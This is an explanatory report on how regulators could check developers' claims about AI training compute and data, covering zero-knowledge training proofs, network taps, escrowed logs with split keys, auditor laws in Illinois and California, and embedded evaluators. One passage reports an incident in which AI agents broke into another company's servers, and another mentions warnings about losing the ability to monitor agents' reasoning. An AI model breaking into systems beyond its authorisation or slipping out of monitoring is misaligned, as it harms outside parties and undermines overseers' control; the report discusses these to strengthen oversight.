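*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZKAudit, an early full design for this task. The developer publishes a commitment to each training example. Public random numbers then set the order of training, because a developer that chose the order itself could use it to plant hidden behaviour in the model. For every batch, the developer proves that it correctly ran the model, calculated the adjustments to the parameters and applied them. After training, it publishes a commitment to the final parameters. An outsider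 can then propose any test that a program can run on the data and the parameters, and the developer returns the result with a proof that it ran the test on the committed versions.

To make these proofs, software rewrites the computation as a grid of whole numbers linked by equations. It turns the grid into polynomials and checks them at random points. Two different polynomials agree at so few points that a wrong grid almost never passes. The grid has no operation for division, so the developer supplies each quotient and the proof checks it by multiplication. To show that a/c rounds to b, the developer proves that

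2a + c = 2cb + r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c

For 7/2, which rounds to 4, this gives 14 + 2 = 16 + 0. When the researchers always rounded down instead, image classifiers lost around ten percentage points of accuracy.

### What ZKAudit costs and what it leaves visible

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZKAudit on small models. These were a film recommender with about a million parameters, judging by its published configuration, and versions of MobileNet v2, an image classifier with about 3.5 million parameters in its standard size. Proving one training step on one image with the standard version took between 48 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the numerical precision. Checking the proof took ten milliseconds. The researchers trained the models in full but did not generate all the proofs, so they estimated the cost of proving whole runs. They found that proving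 a fine-tuning run could cost as little as $282 with a loss of less than one point of accuracy.

These costs rule out such proofs for large language models. A forward pass through MobileNet takes roughly 6×10^8 FLOP per image. At the 48-second rate, one of the researchers' rented machines would need on the order of 10,000 years to prove a single step of the invented run. The researchers expect another technique to cut the cost tenfold or more, but that would still be far too little to make the proofs practical.

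ZKAudit is better at detecting near-duplicates, which simple hashes miss. For a copyright check, the developer uses numerical features extracted from each image to prove that no image in the training set resembles the copyright holder's, so a cropped or recoloured copy could still count as a match. The check cost $108 for 1,020 pictures of flowers, about ten cents each. At that price, checking the 10^10 documents of the invented run against one novel would cost a billion dollars.

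The design hides the data and the parameters but not the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers). Anyone can work out the parameter count from the architecture. The number of published commitments also reveals how many training examples there are. For a language model trained on texts of a standard length, a rival could use these two counts to estimate the total compute, so a range proof would do little to keep that total secret.

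### Proving samples of a large run

Proving every operation also looks infeasible at the scale of a leading model. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that zero-knowledge proofs would make training about 5×10^5 times as expensive. At that rate, each three-second step of the invented run would take 17 days. The architecture that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues described in June 2026 runs training on ordinary chips and proves only small samples of it.

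Alpha writes a specification of one complete training step. It lists every operation in every layer, the numerical precision, the order of additions, the communication between machines and the rule for choosing batches. Alpha keeps the specification private and includes only its hash in the commitment it registers before training. The regulator picks some training examples at random. Alpha runs one step on them and proves that it followed the specification, which links the commitment to a computation Alpha actually ran.

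At every step, Alpha registers hashes covering six intermediate results in each layer. Alpha could still use its cluster for something else and file consistent hashes for a run that never happened, so the design adds a network tap, a passive device on the cables between machines that independently hashes the traffic as it passes.

Suppose one row of inputs to a layer is (2, 1) and one column of its parameters is (3, 4). The matching output is 2×3 + 1×4 = 10. The next operation replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves the 10 alone, and the machine sends the 10 to another machine. If the regulator challenges this output, Alpha reruns the step from stored parameters and proves that

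- the 2, 1, 3 and 4 are in the inputs and parameters it committed to
- they combine to give 10
- the committed output has a 10 in the same place
- the tap recorded a 10 at the corresponding point in the traffic

The regulator receives the hashes and a "pass" but none of the four numbers. The same public program checks every developer's proofs, and only the private specification differs.

A real matrix has millions of outputs, so the regulator challenges a random selection. With 4,605 outputs per matrix, it would almost certainly catch an error that affected 1% of them. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, sampling makes the proof of a step roughly a hundred thousand times smaller. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate these costs at $2 per chip-hour:

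| What Alpha proves | Time on 1,024 chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation, such as a matrix multiplication | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A whole training step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

### Compute claims are cheaper to check

A developer that wants to understate its compute has to leave traces that other kinds of cheating may not.

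- If the model is wider than Alpha specified, the hash tree of its parameters has the wrong shape. If it has extra layers, the chain of layer hashes ends too early. One challenge can expose either.
- If Alpha trains for extra steps, the tap counts more exchanges between machines than the log has steps.
- If Alpha trains on α times as much data as it committed to, some batches contain text from outside the committed dataset. Checking Q random inputs catches this with probability 1 − α^(−Q). For the invented run with a fifth of its tokens left out, α is 1.25, and 21 checks give a 99% chance.

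These checks would cost about $15,000 to $25,000. Challenging 500 to 1,000 whole steps to guard against any kind of cheating would cost $7 million to $14 million. Claims about what the data contains leave no such traces, so checking them requires the denser sampling.

The design still reveals the compute total. Alpha publicly declares a limit in advance, and each step proof updates a public running count and shows that it is still under the limit. A rival that guessed the invented run's batch size could work out the parameter count from the compute of a single step. In principle, Alpha could keep the count in a commitment and finish with a range proof, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues don't propose this.

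Storage also limits the regulator's checks. The invented run's parameters take up 400 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a copy from every step would fill 400 petabytes. One hour of copies would take 480 terabytes, which a company with a cluster this size could manage, but the regulator would then have to issue and settle its challenges hour by hour, before Alpha deleted the copies. Otherwise, Alpha would have to save enough at its checkpoints to reconstruct any later step exactly.

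### Estimates, and what they leave out

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the system would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a run with a budget of $100 million. Most of this comes from making training exactly repeatable. Chips round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and Alpha has to force a fixed order. In the researchers' test of a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s, this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. They estimate that hashing would add another 0.5% to 1.5%. Nobody has run the whole system at any size.

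The estimate also assumes a relatively easy way of dividing the work among chips. Many large runs split individual layers across the chips in one machine, and the available repeatable settings for this reduce communication bandwidth by at least 64%. The researchers think special software could avoid most of the loss.

The researchers expect a deployable prototype within about 36 months, which would be mid-2029, and list 13 problems to solve first. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which no one has yet done in zero knowledge for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips actually use. The first target is a model with a million parameters, 200,000 times smaller than the one in the invented run, and failure at that stage could force a redesign. Three years therefore seems optimistic, though the researchers estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten.

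The base design excludes mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, both common in leading models, as well as training spread over several data centres. The researchers describe all three as extensions they could add later. Until they do, a developer could prove that its pretraining was below the EU's threshold even if reinforcement learning took the model's total compute above it.

Honest developers could also fail a check because chips occasionally make silent errors. At the rates the researchers cite, the invented run's 8.3 million chip-hours would contain about 80 to 800 errors. A single error looks the same as deliberate tampering, so the regulator would have to decide how many failures to tolerate, and a careful cheat could try to stay under that limit.

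### Fingerprints and replay on the developer's machine

*Training Witnesses*, a paper from September 2026, describes a system meant to let researchers prove that they trained a model on the data they report. It already works on real training runs, though small ones. A program on the developer's machine records every update in a signed chain. Each record contains fingerprints of the batch, the parameters and the optimizer state (the running figures that shape the next update). The program immediately replays about 1% of the updates and compares the results.

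The program fingerprints the parameters at every step, so the fingerprint has to be quick to compute. It multiplies each row of parameters by fixed random directions and hashes the results. If a row is (5, 1, 2) and the only direction is (1, 2, 3), the result is 5 + 2 + 6 = 13. Changing any single parameter changes the result, so a cheat has to alter at least two to keep it at 13, for example by changing the row to (7, 0, 2). With more directions, a hidden change has to touch more parameters, so a replay is more likely to reveal it.

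The researchers tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Training a 2.02-billion-parameter model on two chips took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. A 19% slowdown would add nearly a week to the hypothetical 35-day run. The researchers also tried to alter a 100-million-parameter model without changing its fingerprint, but failed in every attempt they report.

Replaying 1% of the updates catches widespread cheating easily but is less reliable for a single book. If Alpha trained on a pirated novel in 64 batches and declared other text in its place, the replay would have a 47% chance of including at least one of those batches. A regulator who opened a few hundred batches would have a much lower chance of finding one, and with replay the data never leaves Alpha's machines.

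For data that Alpha does declare, the certificate includes a hash of every short run of tokens, so that a verifier can search for a passage. These hashes may reveal much of the data. A simple formula computes each hash from the previous hash, the token dropped from the run and the token added to it. If the certificate lists the hashes in order and the formula's constants are public, a reader could recover most of the text by trying every token in a vocabulary of 100,000 at each step. Even if the hashes were in random order, a rival could test whether any public document was in the data.

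The verifier also needs the model's starting state and its finished parameters. Research groups that publish their models have no reason to object, but for Alpha those parameters are the product, and it would have to give them to the regulator. The certificate verifies the data and the updates but not the total compute used.

The system depends on a tamper-resistant program that holds the signing keys and selects which updates to replay, on a machine that the developer controls. *Training Witnesses* assumes that the developer can't forge the program's behaviour, extract its code or modify it without invalidating the certificate. To make tampering harder, the system scrambles the program and hides its keys within the code, a technique known as white-box cryptography. Researchers broke the best-known early white-box design, from 2002, within about two years. Parts of the checker also share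 a Python process with the developer's own code, and the paper calls the protection of those parts "best-effort". A zero-knowledge proof of the program's work could replace the assumption of tamper resistance, but the speeds were measured without one.

### What the regulator and the developer still have to trust

A proof of training shows only that Alpha followed its specification, and the regulator sees only a hash of that specification. The public checking program therefore has to define compute as the law does, and someone has to confirm this. If the program's formula left out an operation that counts towards the threshold, every developer's proof would still pass, but with a total that was too low. An error in how the program models a particular chip's rounding would be more likely to make honest developers fail.

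The cryptography also requires some trust. ZKAudit's cheaper version uses public values that more than 75 participants generated together, and it is secure as long as at least one participant was honest. Another version avoids this step but produces larger proofs.

The network tap is a more practical problem, because neither side will want the other to supply it. The device handles the raw traffic between Alpha's machines, so if the regulator builds it, Alpha has to trust that it outputs only hashes. If Alpha builds it, the regulator has to trust that it hashes the real traffic. Whoever installs the taps also has to check that no cable bypasses them. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer a device that the auditor owns and whose open design both sides can inspect, but nobody has built one that is fast enough. As a stopgap, they suggest network cards that sign what they observe, though both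 sides would then have to trust the cards' manufacturer.

The tap combines its hashes with a secret key so that the regulator can't test guesses about the traffic. The regulator doesn't hold this key in the basic design, and the security argument assumes that Alpha and the tap don't collude. A tap also can't observe traffic between chips inside one machine, or traffic in a second cluster that Alpha never declared.

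Finally, the regulator has to understand what it receives. The finished proof is about 200 kilobytes, and an official can verify it on a laptop in milliseconds, but few officials could tell whether the proven statement matches the legal question. Most agencies would have to rely on a small group of cryptographers, some of whom probably work for developers. Since every developer would use the same checking program, a regulator could at least publish it and pay independent experts to look for errors before accepting any proofs.

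## Auditors and escrow agents who hold the records

Much of the equipment needed to verify a whole training run doesn't exist yet, but a regulator can already have an auditor read the developer's records and report a conclusion, such as "this run used more than 10^25 FLOP". An escrow agent keeps a copy of the records, releases it only on agreed conditions, and never needs to read it.

One firm could both audit the records and hold them in escrow, but it is safer to use two. An auditor needs engineers who understand training, and those engineers are the most likely to remember something useful to a rival. An escrow agent needs only secure storage and careful procedures. Using separate firms also lets the regulator check the auditor's work. If Alpha's auditor concludes that the invented run stayed below the threshold and an employee later disputes this, the regulator can send another auditor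 to examine the copy in escrow.

### Depositing a training log

Suppose Alpha registered Merkle roots every hour during the invented run and now has to put the records themselves in escrow.

1. Alpha encrypts the records, together with the salts from its Merkle trees, and sends the files to the agent. Without the salts, nobody could match the records to the roots.
2. The agent hashes the encrypted files and sends Alpha and the regulator a signed receipt containing the hash.
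3. An auditor checks that the files decrypt to the records Alpha committed to.
4. The agent stores the files until someone claims that a condition for release has occurred.
5. The agent tells Alpha, which has perhaps ten working days to object. If it objects, a court or an arbitrator decides.
6. The holders of the key decrypt the part of the deposit that the condition covers, and the regulator compares it with the registered roots.

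Checking the contents is the hardest part. The Merkle roots were computed from the readable records, and the agent has only the encrypted ones, so it can't recompute the roots. Its receipt shows that the files haven't changed since the deposit, but Alpha could have deposited 40 terabytes of random noise. The auditor could decrypt everything on an isolated machine, recompute the roots and wipe the machine. It would take less work to encrypt each line of the log with its own key and open only 300 lines, chosen after the deposit using a public random value. That would very probably expose a deposit in which 1% of the lines were unreadable or didn't match the roots.

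Storage costs little by comparison. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing the hypothetical run's training data would cost $800 a month, and storing a hundred checkpoints of 400 gigabytes each would cost another $800 a month.

The conditions for release should be facts that a clerk can verify. "A court has ordered release" and "Alpha hasn't answered a formal request within 30 days" both qualify, whereas "Alpha has misled the regulator" requires a judgement that an escrow agent can't make. Alpha's insolvency should also be a condition, because a bankrupt company may stop paying for the servers that hold its logs.

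Escrow makes it safer to notify a developer before a regulator obtains its records. California's SB 53 leaves the unredacted copy of a published document with the developer, so a subpoena gives a dishonest company time to alter or destroy it. If the file is in escrow, the developer can use the notice period to object but can't change or destroy the file.

### Splitting the key

If the agent held the whole key, a dishonest employee or a hacker could read the deposit. Alpha can instead divide the key into three shares, so that any two reveal the key and a single share reveals nothing. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979, which relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

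Suppose the key is 42 and the arithmetic wraps round at the prime number 97. Alpha picks a random slope, 30, and calculates three points on the line

share(x) = 42 + 30x

Alpha keeps the share for x = 1, which is 72. The regulator gets the share for x = 2, which is 102 and wraps round to 5. The agent gets the share for x = 3, which is 132 and wraps round to 35.

If the regulator and the agent cooperate, they subtract 5 from 35 to find the slope, 30. They then subtract the slope twice from the regulator's share, which gives 5 − 60 = −55, and this wraps round to the key, 42. The agent can't find the key alone, because for every possible key from 0 to 96, exactly one slope gives a share of 35 at x = 3, so its share doesn't make any key more likely than another. Real keys are 256 bits long, but the method is the same.

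The regulator and the agent can therefore open the deposit together if Alpha refuses or no longer exists, but neither can open it alone. If the regulator loses its share, Alpha and the agent can recover the key. This does no harm because Alpha already has the records and can't alter what it has committed to.

Alpha could sabotage the arrangement by handing out shares that don't fit together. To rule this out, it can file Pedersen commitments to the key and the slope. Adding the commitment to 42 and twice the commitment to 30 gives a commitment to 102, which must match the regulator's share of 5. But this doesn't prove that the key opens the files. To check that, the regulator and the agent need a rehearsal. They combine their shares on an isolated machine, derive the keys to the 300 sampled lines themselves, and then wipe the machine.

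If one key unlocked the whole deposit, releasing that key would expose every record. Alpha should use a separate key for each hour of the step log and another for the data manifest, so that releasing keys to settle a dispute about compute doesn't reveal its mixture weights.

Key splitting also protects against break-ins. If the regulator and the agent each had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of both in the same year would be 0.04%, assuming the breaches were independent. They may not be, because the regulator and the agent might use the same cloud provider. Splitting the key three ways also can't protect Alpha if the regulator and the agent collude, since the arrangement depends on those two being able to overrule Alpha. A cautious developer could ask for a fourth share, held by a court, and a rule that any three shares are needed.

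### Incomplete and unusable deposits

Companies have used software escrow for decades. A customer that depends on a supplier's program asks the supplier to deposit the source code with an escrow agent, who releases it if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. Customers sometimes discover only then that the deposit is useless. The code may be several versions old because the supplier stopped sending updates. The supplier may have left out the build instructions, outside libraries or particular compiler needed to turn the code into a working program, or encrypted an archive without recording the password.

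Escrow companies sell tests for these problems, from checking that the files open to rebuilding the whole program. Some have reported that most of the deposits they test are incomplete. They have an interest in finding faults, but the claim is plausible, since suppliers gain little from a good deposit and may expect that nobody will ever open it.

Training records can fail in the same ways. The step log identifies each batch by a number, and nobody can tell which texts a batch contained without the code that assigned the numbers. The manifest may point to folders on a storage system that Alpha has since shut down. The regulator can't reproduce the next step from an intact checkpoint without the exact software version. The deposit could still match its Merkle root in each case, because a match shows that the records are unchanged but doesn't show whether they are enough to work with.

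The best test is for an auditor who has never used Alpha's systems to do the regulator's job once in advance. The auditor would use the deposit to recalculate the compute total, trace a randomly chosen training step to the texts it used, and rerun that step. Rerunning one step of the invented run on 100 chips would take about five minutes at the original efficiency. Alpha would have to repeat the test whenever it changed its software, which software suppliers tend to neglect to do.

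### Three state laws on auditors

Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, but none of these laws requires escrow. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July, and its final text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Two California bills became law on 9 September, and their final texts are in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

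| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028 | Auditors of compliance with state law must register from 2029 | The state must set criteria for designating expert auditors by 2028, but developers needn't use them |
| Who accredits auditors | Nobody; the developer picks one with "demonstrated competence" | The Government Operations Agency registers them but doesn't endorse them | The Government Operations Agency designates them |
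| Access owed to the auditor | Everything "reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents | None, but the report must describe any material gaps in access | None |
| What must stay confidential | Whatever the developer's security rules cover | Nothing specific | Nothing specific, but poor cybersecurity can cost an auditor its designation |
| How long records are kept | The developer keeps the unredacted audit report while the model is deployed and for five more years | The auditor keeps its report and supporting documents for at least ten years | The auditor keeps unredacted versions of its own annual reports for five years |
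| What the state receives | A redacted copy of the audit report | The auditor's registration details, but no audit report | An annual report on the auditor's methods and funding, but no audit results |

Illinois gives auditors the most access. Its act has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, so it could apply to the larger run that follows Alpha's hypothetical one. If Alpha had blacked out a page about how it filters dangerous biology from its training data, the auditor could read the original.

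However, Alpha could insist that the auditor read the page on Alpha's premises and take no notes or copies. The auditor would then have to describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, but might have nothing in its files to support its conclusions. The state might also be unable to check those conclusions, because Alpha only has to send it a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the full one, and the same redactions apply if the state asks for access. The act exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers from public-records requests if the state obtains them, but doesn't give the state a right to demand them.

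The Illinois audit also covers less than a regulator interested in training records would want. It tests whether the developer has complied with its duties on safety frameworks and transparency reports, which don't require a compute total or a data mix. An auditor might still need training records to check what Alpha has written about its filter. As with SB 53, a developer that wrongly considered itself exempt would never hire an auditor.

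In California, a developer must protect its secrets mainly by contract. Earlier drafts of AB 1405 restricted auditors from disclosing confidential information and barred them from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law dropped both rules. It bars individual auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit, and bars firms from assigning anyone to the audit who worked on the audited subject for that company in the previous 12 months. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own rules instead. By contrast, the European Commission's outside experts are legally required to maintain secrecy.

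The ten-year retention rule could conflict with the security rules that Illinois allows. If one firm audited Alpha for both states, California would require the firm to keep the documents supporting its results, but Alpha could forbid the firm to copy them. The firm could keep a hash of every record it relied on and leave the records in escrow. A later investigator could then find the same records and confirm they were unchanged. It is unclear whether California would accept hashes as supporting documentation.

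### Publication rights at Anthropic and OpenAI

Developers and evaluators are already negotiating similar questions without a law. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control".

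In October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that as of 5 October the companies were still asking for strict editorial control. The companies worried that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

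Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

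A few days later Anthropic announced its terms with METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the withheld text. These terms apply to the highest of three tiers of evaluators. Those in the middle tier get less information but similar publication rights, and those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

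METR's access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of Anthropic's models. Without the architecture, an evaluator would struggle to confirm the parameter count, which it needs to check a compute claim with the formula 6ND. It could still use the hardware formula if it could see the cluster's logs.

Anthropic had proposed similar limits for a national law in June. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of that bill, quotes the proposal. Under the proposal, evaluators could not copy, retain or disclose confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. They could otherwise generally publish what they liked, including whether they thought the developer's redactions were appropriate. An evaluator under these terms could tell readers whether a claim about compute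 was true, but probably couldn't publish the total compute used.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for Apollo. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, who will see some training data, checkpoints and records of interventions during training. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined.

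According to thezvi, these terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The evaluators have no access to OpenAI's internal chat, they can talk to only some employees, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. But thezvi welcomes the agreements as a first step.

METR now has agreements with both companies, so any ban on working at two laboratories must apply to individuals, not whole organisations. This is fortunate for regulators, because a ban on organisations would make it very difficult to produce comparisons like METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement is worth more than a developer's own explanation of its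 redactions because it comes from an outsider who has read the original.

But evaluators can also censor themselves. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reuters reports that the two nonprofits stood by their findings but acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. If OpenAI had committed to its transcripts in a Merkle tree with a known number of entries, the investigators could have counted the missing ones on the first day.

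### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company said they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in a public letter, and it denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns.

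The researchers dispute this. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. In a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI said it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR but gave him no details. He added that "talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking intellectual property. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

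OpenAI didn't specify what information the three had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Either way, OpenAI employees now have a reason to tell evaluators less. Auditors depend on employees, because an engineer who worked on a training run is far more likely than an auditor to notice that a dataset is missing from the manifest.

The Illinois act only partly solves this problem because it doesn't cover reports to auditors. It protects certain employees who tell the state, a federal authority, or people with authority inside the company about a violation or a catastrophic danger. An engineer who told Alpha's auditor about the missing dataset would have to rely on other whistleblower law. The legislature could extend the act to cover reports to auditors, and the audit contract could specify which records employees may show and discuss.

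### Paying, rotating and insuring auditors

Alpha may prefer an auditor to a regulator because it can choose the auditor and sign a contract with it, but that arrangement is a drawback for the regulator. In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The law forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that reports serious faults may still lose next year's contract. Embedded evaluators face similar pressure even if they are unpaid, because the developer can withdraw their access.

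A pool would remove much of this pressure. Developers would pay into a fund, and the regulator would assign the auditors and pay them a fixed fee from it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested this idea in a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally choose and pay the auditors who measure their pollution. Some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors paid from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The experiment changed several things at once, including adding a bonus for accuracy in the second year, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the pool. Auditing a training run is also harder than measuring smoke.

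Illinois could set up a pool fairly easily. The state already charges large developers a pro rata share of the cost of administering the act, and the legislature could add audit fees to the same bill. Finding enough qualified auditors would be harder. If only three firms can audit a training run and two of them already do other work for Alpha, random assignment does little to make the auditor independent.

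Rotating auditors has the same problem and also spreads secrets. Replacing the auditor every two years would stop it from becoming too friendly with Alpha, but over ten years five firms would have learned Alpha's mixture weights. Changing only the lead auditor, as American rules for auditing public companies require, exposes the records to fewer people but does less about the firm's wish to keep a client.

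An auditor that also works for Alpha's rivals can leak secrets without copying a file. Someone who has read Alpha's manifest might later ask Beta why it repeats a certain public collection only once, and Beta's engineers could guess that Alpha repeats it more often. Separate teams for competing clients would reduce this risk, as would a waiting period before staff move from one to another. The Illinois act bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer but doesn't mention work for competitors.

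A breach does more damage when many developers share an auditor. Suppose ten developers each use a different auditor, and each auditor has a 2% chance of a serious breach each year. On average, one developer's secrets leak every five years. If all ten use the same firm and the risk is still 2%, all ten developers' secrets leak together about once every 50 years, so the average number of leaks is unchanged. A shared firm could afford better security, but it would also be a much more attractive target. Split keys protect the files in escrow but not the auditor's own readable notes, which California's law may require it to keep for ten years.

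Liability gives auditors a reason to be careful, but the new laws impose little of it. Illinois can fine developers up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but these fines don't apply to an auditor that signs a false report. California may revoke the registration of an auditor that breaks the rules and refer it to the Attorney General. Alpha could sue an auditor or escrow agent that leaked its records, but escrow contracts often cap the agent's liability. The law could require minimum insurance, although an insurer would have as much trouble as a court in valuing Alpha's lead over its competitors.

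Liability can also affect what developers want from an audit. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. That would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit.

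Accreditation could exclude the weakest firms, and SB 813 comes closest to providing it. Its criteria cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. But California has until 1 January 2028 to publish them, the day the audit duty in Illinois begins. The first Illinois auditors may therefore start work before any state has vetted them.

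## Running a regulator's queries where the records are kept

A clean room lets a regulator check a developer's claim without anyone outside the company reading the records. It is a controlled environment where the regulator's queries, which are short programs, run on the records, and only results that have been checked can leave. An auditor has to read the records to check the same claim, and may remember them for years.

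### From dummy data to a released answer

The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, open-source software for querying data that its owner won't hand over. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined to run AI evaluations through PySyft. Suppose the AI Office used it to check whether the invented training run exceeded 10^25 FLOP.

1. Alpha supplies dummy data, which has the same fields as its step log but made-up values.
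2. The AI Office writes a program that adds up the compute in every line and returns "yes" if the total is above 10^25.
3. It tests the program on the dummy data and corrects any errors.
4. Alpha reads the program and approves it or asks for changes.
5. The program runs on the real log, on a server that Alpha controls.
6. Alpha checks the result and releases it.

The dummy data determines what the regulator knows to ask about. If Alpha left the reinforcement learning field out of the dummy log, the AI Office might write a program that didn't count reinforcement learning. The law should therefore fix the list of fields, or Alpha should commit to the list along with the records.

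### What the pilots asked and what came back

OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes the pilot closest to testing a data claim. The evaluator searched a private training set hosted by the research group EleutherAI for information about three fairly harmless biological agents, which stood in for dangerous ones. The query flagged about 60 of more than 200,000 documents because they used a given term unusually often. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary.

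| Search term | Share of all documents returned | Share of returned documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" (a soil bacterium) | 0.01% | 79% | 79% |
| "RSV" (a respiratory virus) | 0.03% | 11% | 60% |
| "influenza" | 0.03% | 21% | 57% |

The researchers could calculate the last two columns because they already knew which documents were relevant. A regulator searching Alpha's data wouldn't know how many it had missed, so OpenMined advises evaluators to measure a query's accuracy beforehand. For example, the AI Office could hide 100 altered copies of a novel in the dummy data and count how many its program found.

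The manual check wouldn't work for a dataset the size of Alpha's. If the invented run's 10^10 documents produced matches at the same rate as "influenza", the query would flag three million of them. At that scale, the program itself has to reduce its findings to a count or a yes-or-no answer.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes a 2023 pilot with the French video platform Dailymotion. Researchers asked whether its recommendation algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos. Dailymotion loaded a table that linked each video's title and tags to how strongly the algorithm recommended it, then approved the researchers' code. They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing* reports that researchers audited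 LinkedIn's recommendations with the software used in the Dailymotion pilot.

OpenMined timed a 2024 trial with the UK AI Safety Institute and the developer Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the two organisations ran five rows of biology questions through GPT-2, an old public model. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds to transfer the files, run the test and return the results. Beers and Toner say only that the evaluation ran in under two hours. Neither side had a real secret at stake, so a query that Alpha's lawyers had to approve would probably take much longer.

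### Substitute records and smuggled copies

In the basic arrangement, Alpha controls the server, so it could run the AI Office's program on a copy of the log with a fifth of the tokens removed. OpenMined acknowledges that evaluators need better evidence that a query ran as specified and on the promised data.

A commitment can provide part of that evidence. The program would first recompute the Merkle root from the records it receives, and stop if the result didn't match the root Alpha registered during training. At a gigabyte per second per machine, hashing the 40 terabytes of training text would take 11 hours on one machine or about seven minutes on 100. As with any commitment, a match doesn't prove that the records are true.

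Alpha could also run the right program on the right records and then report a different answer. To prevent this, the clean room has to sign the root, the hash of the program and the answer together. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) uses signed records of this kind for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data. Each processing step produces a signed record with hashes of its input, its code and its output. An auditor can follow these records from the original data to the finished model and see whether anyone skipped a filter. Training ran less than 12% slower with this system.

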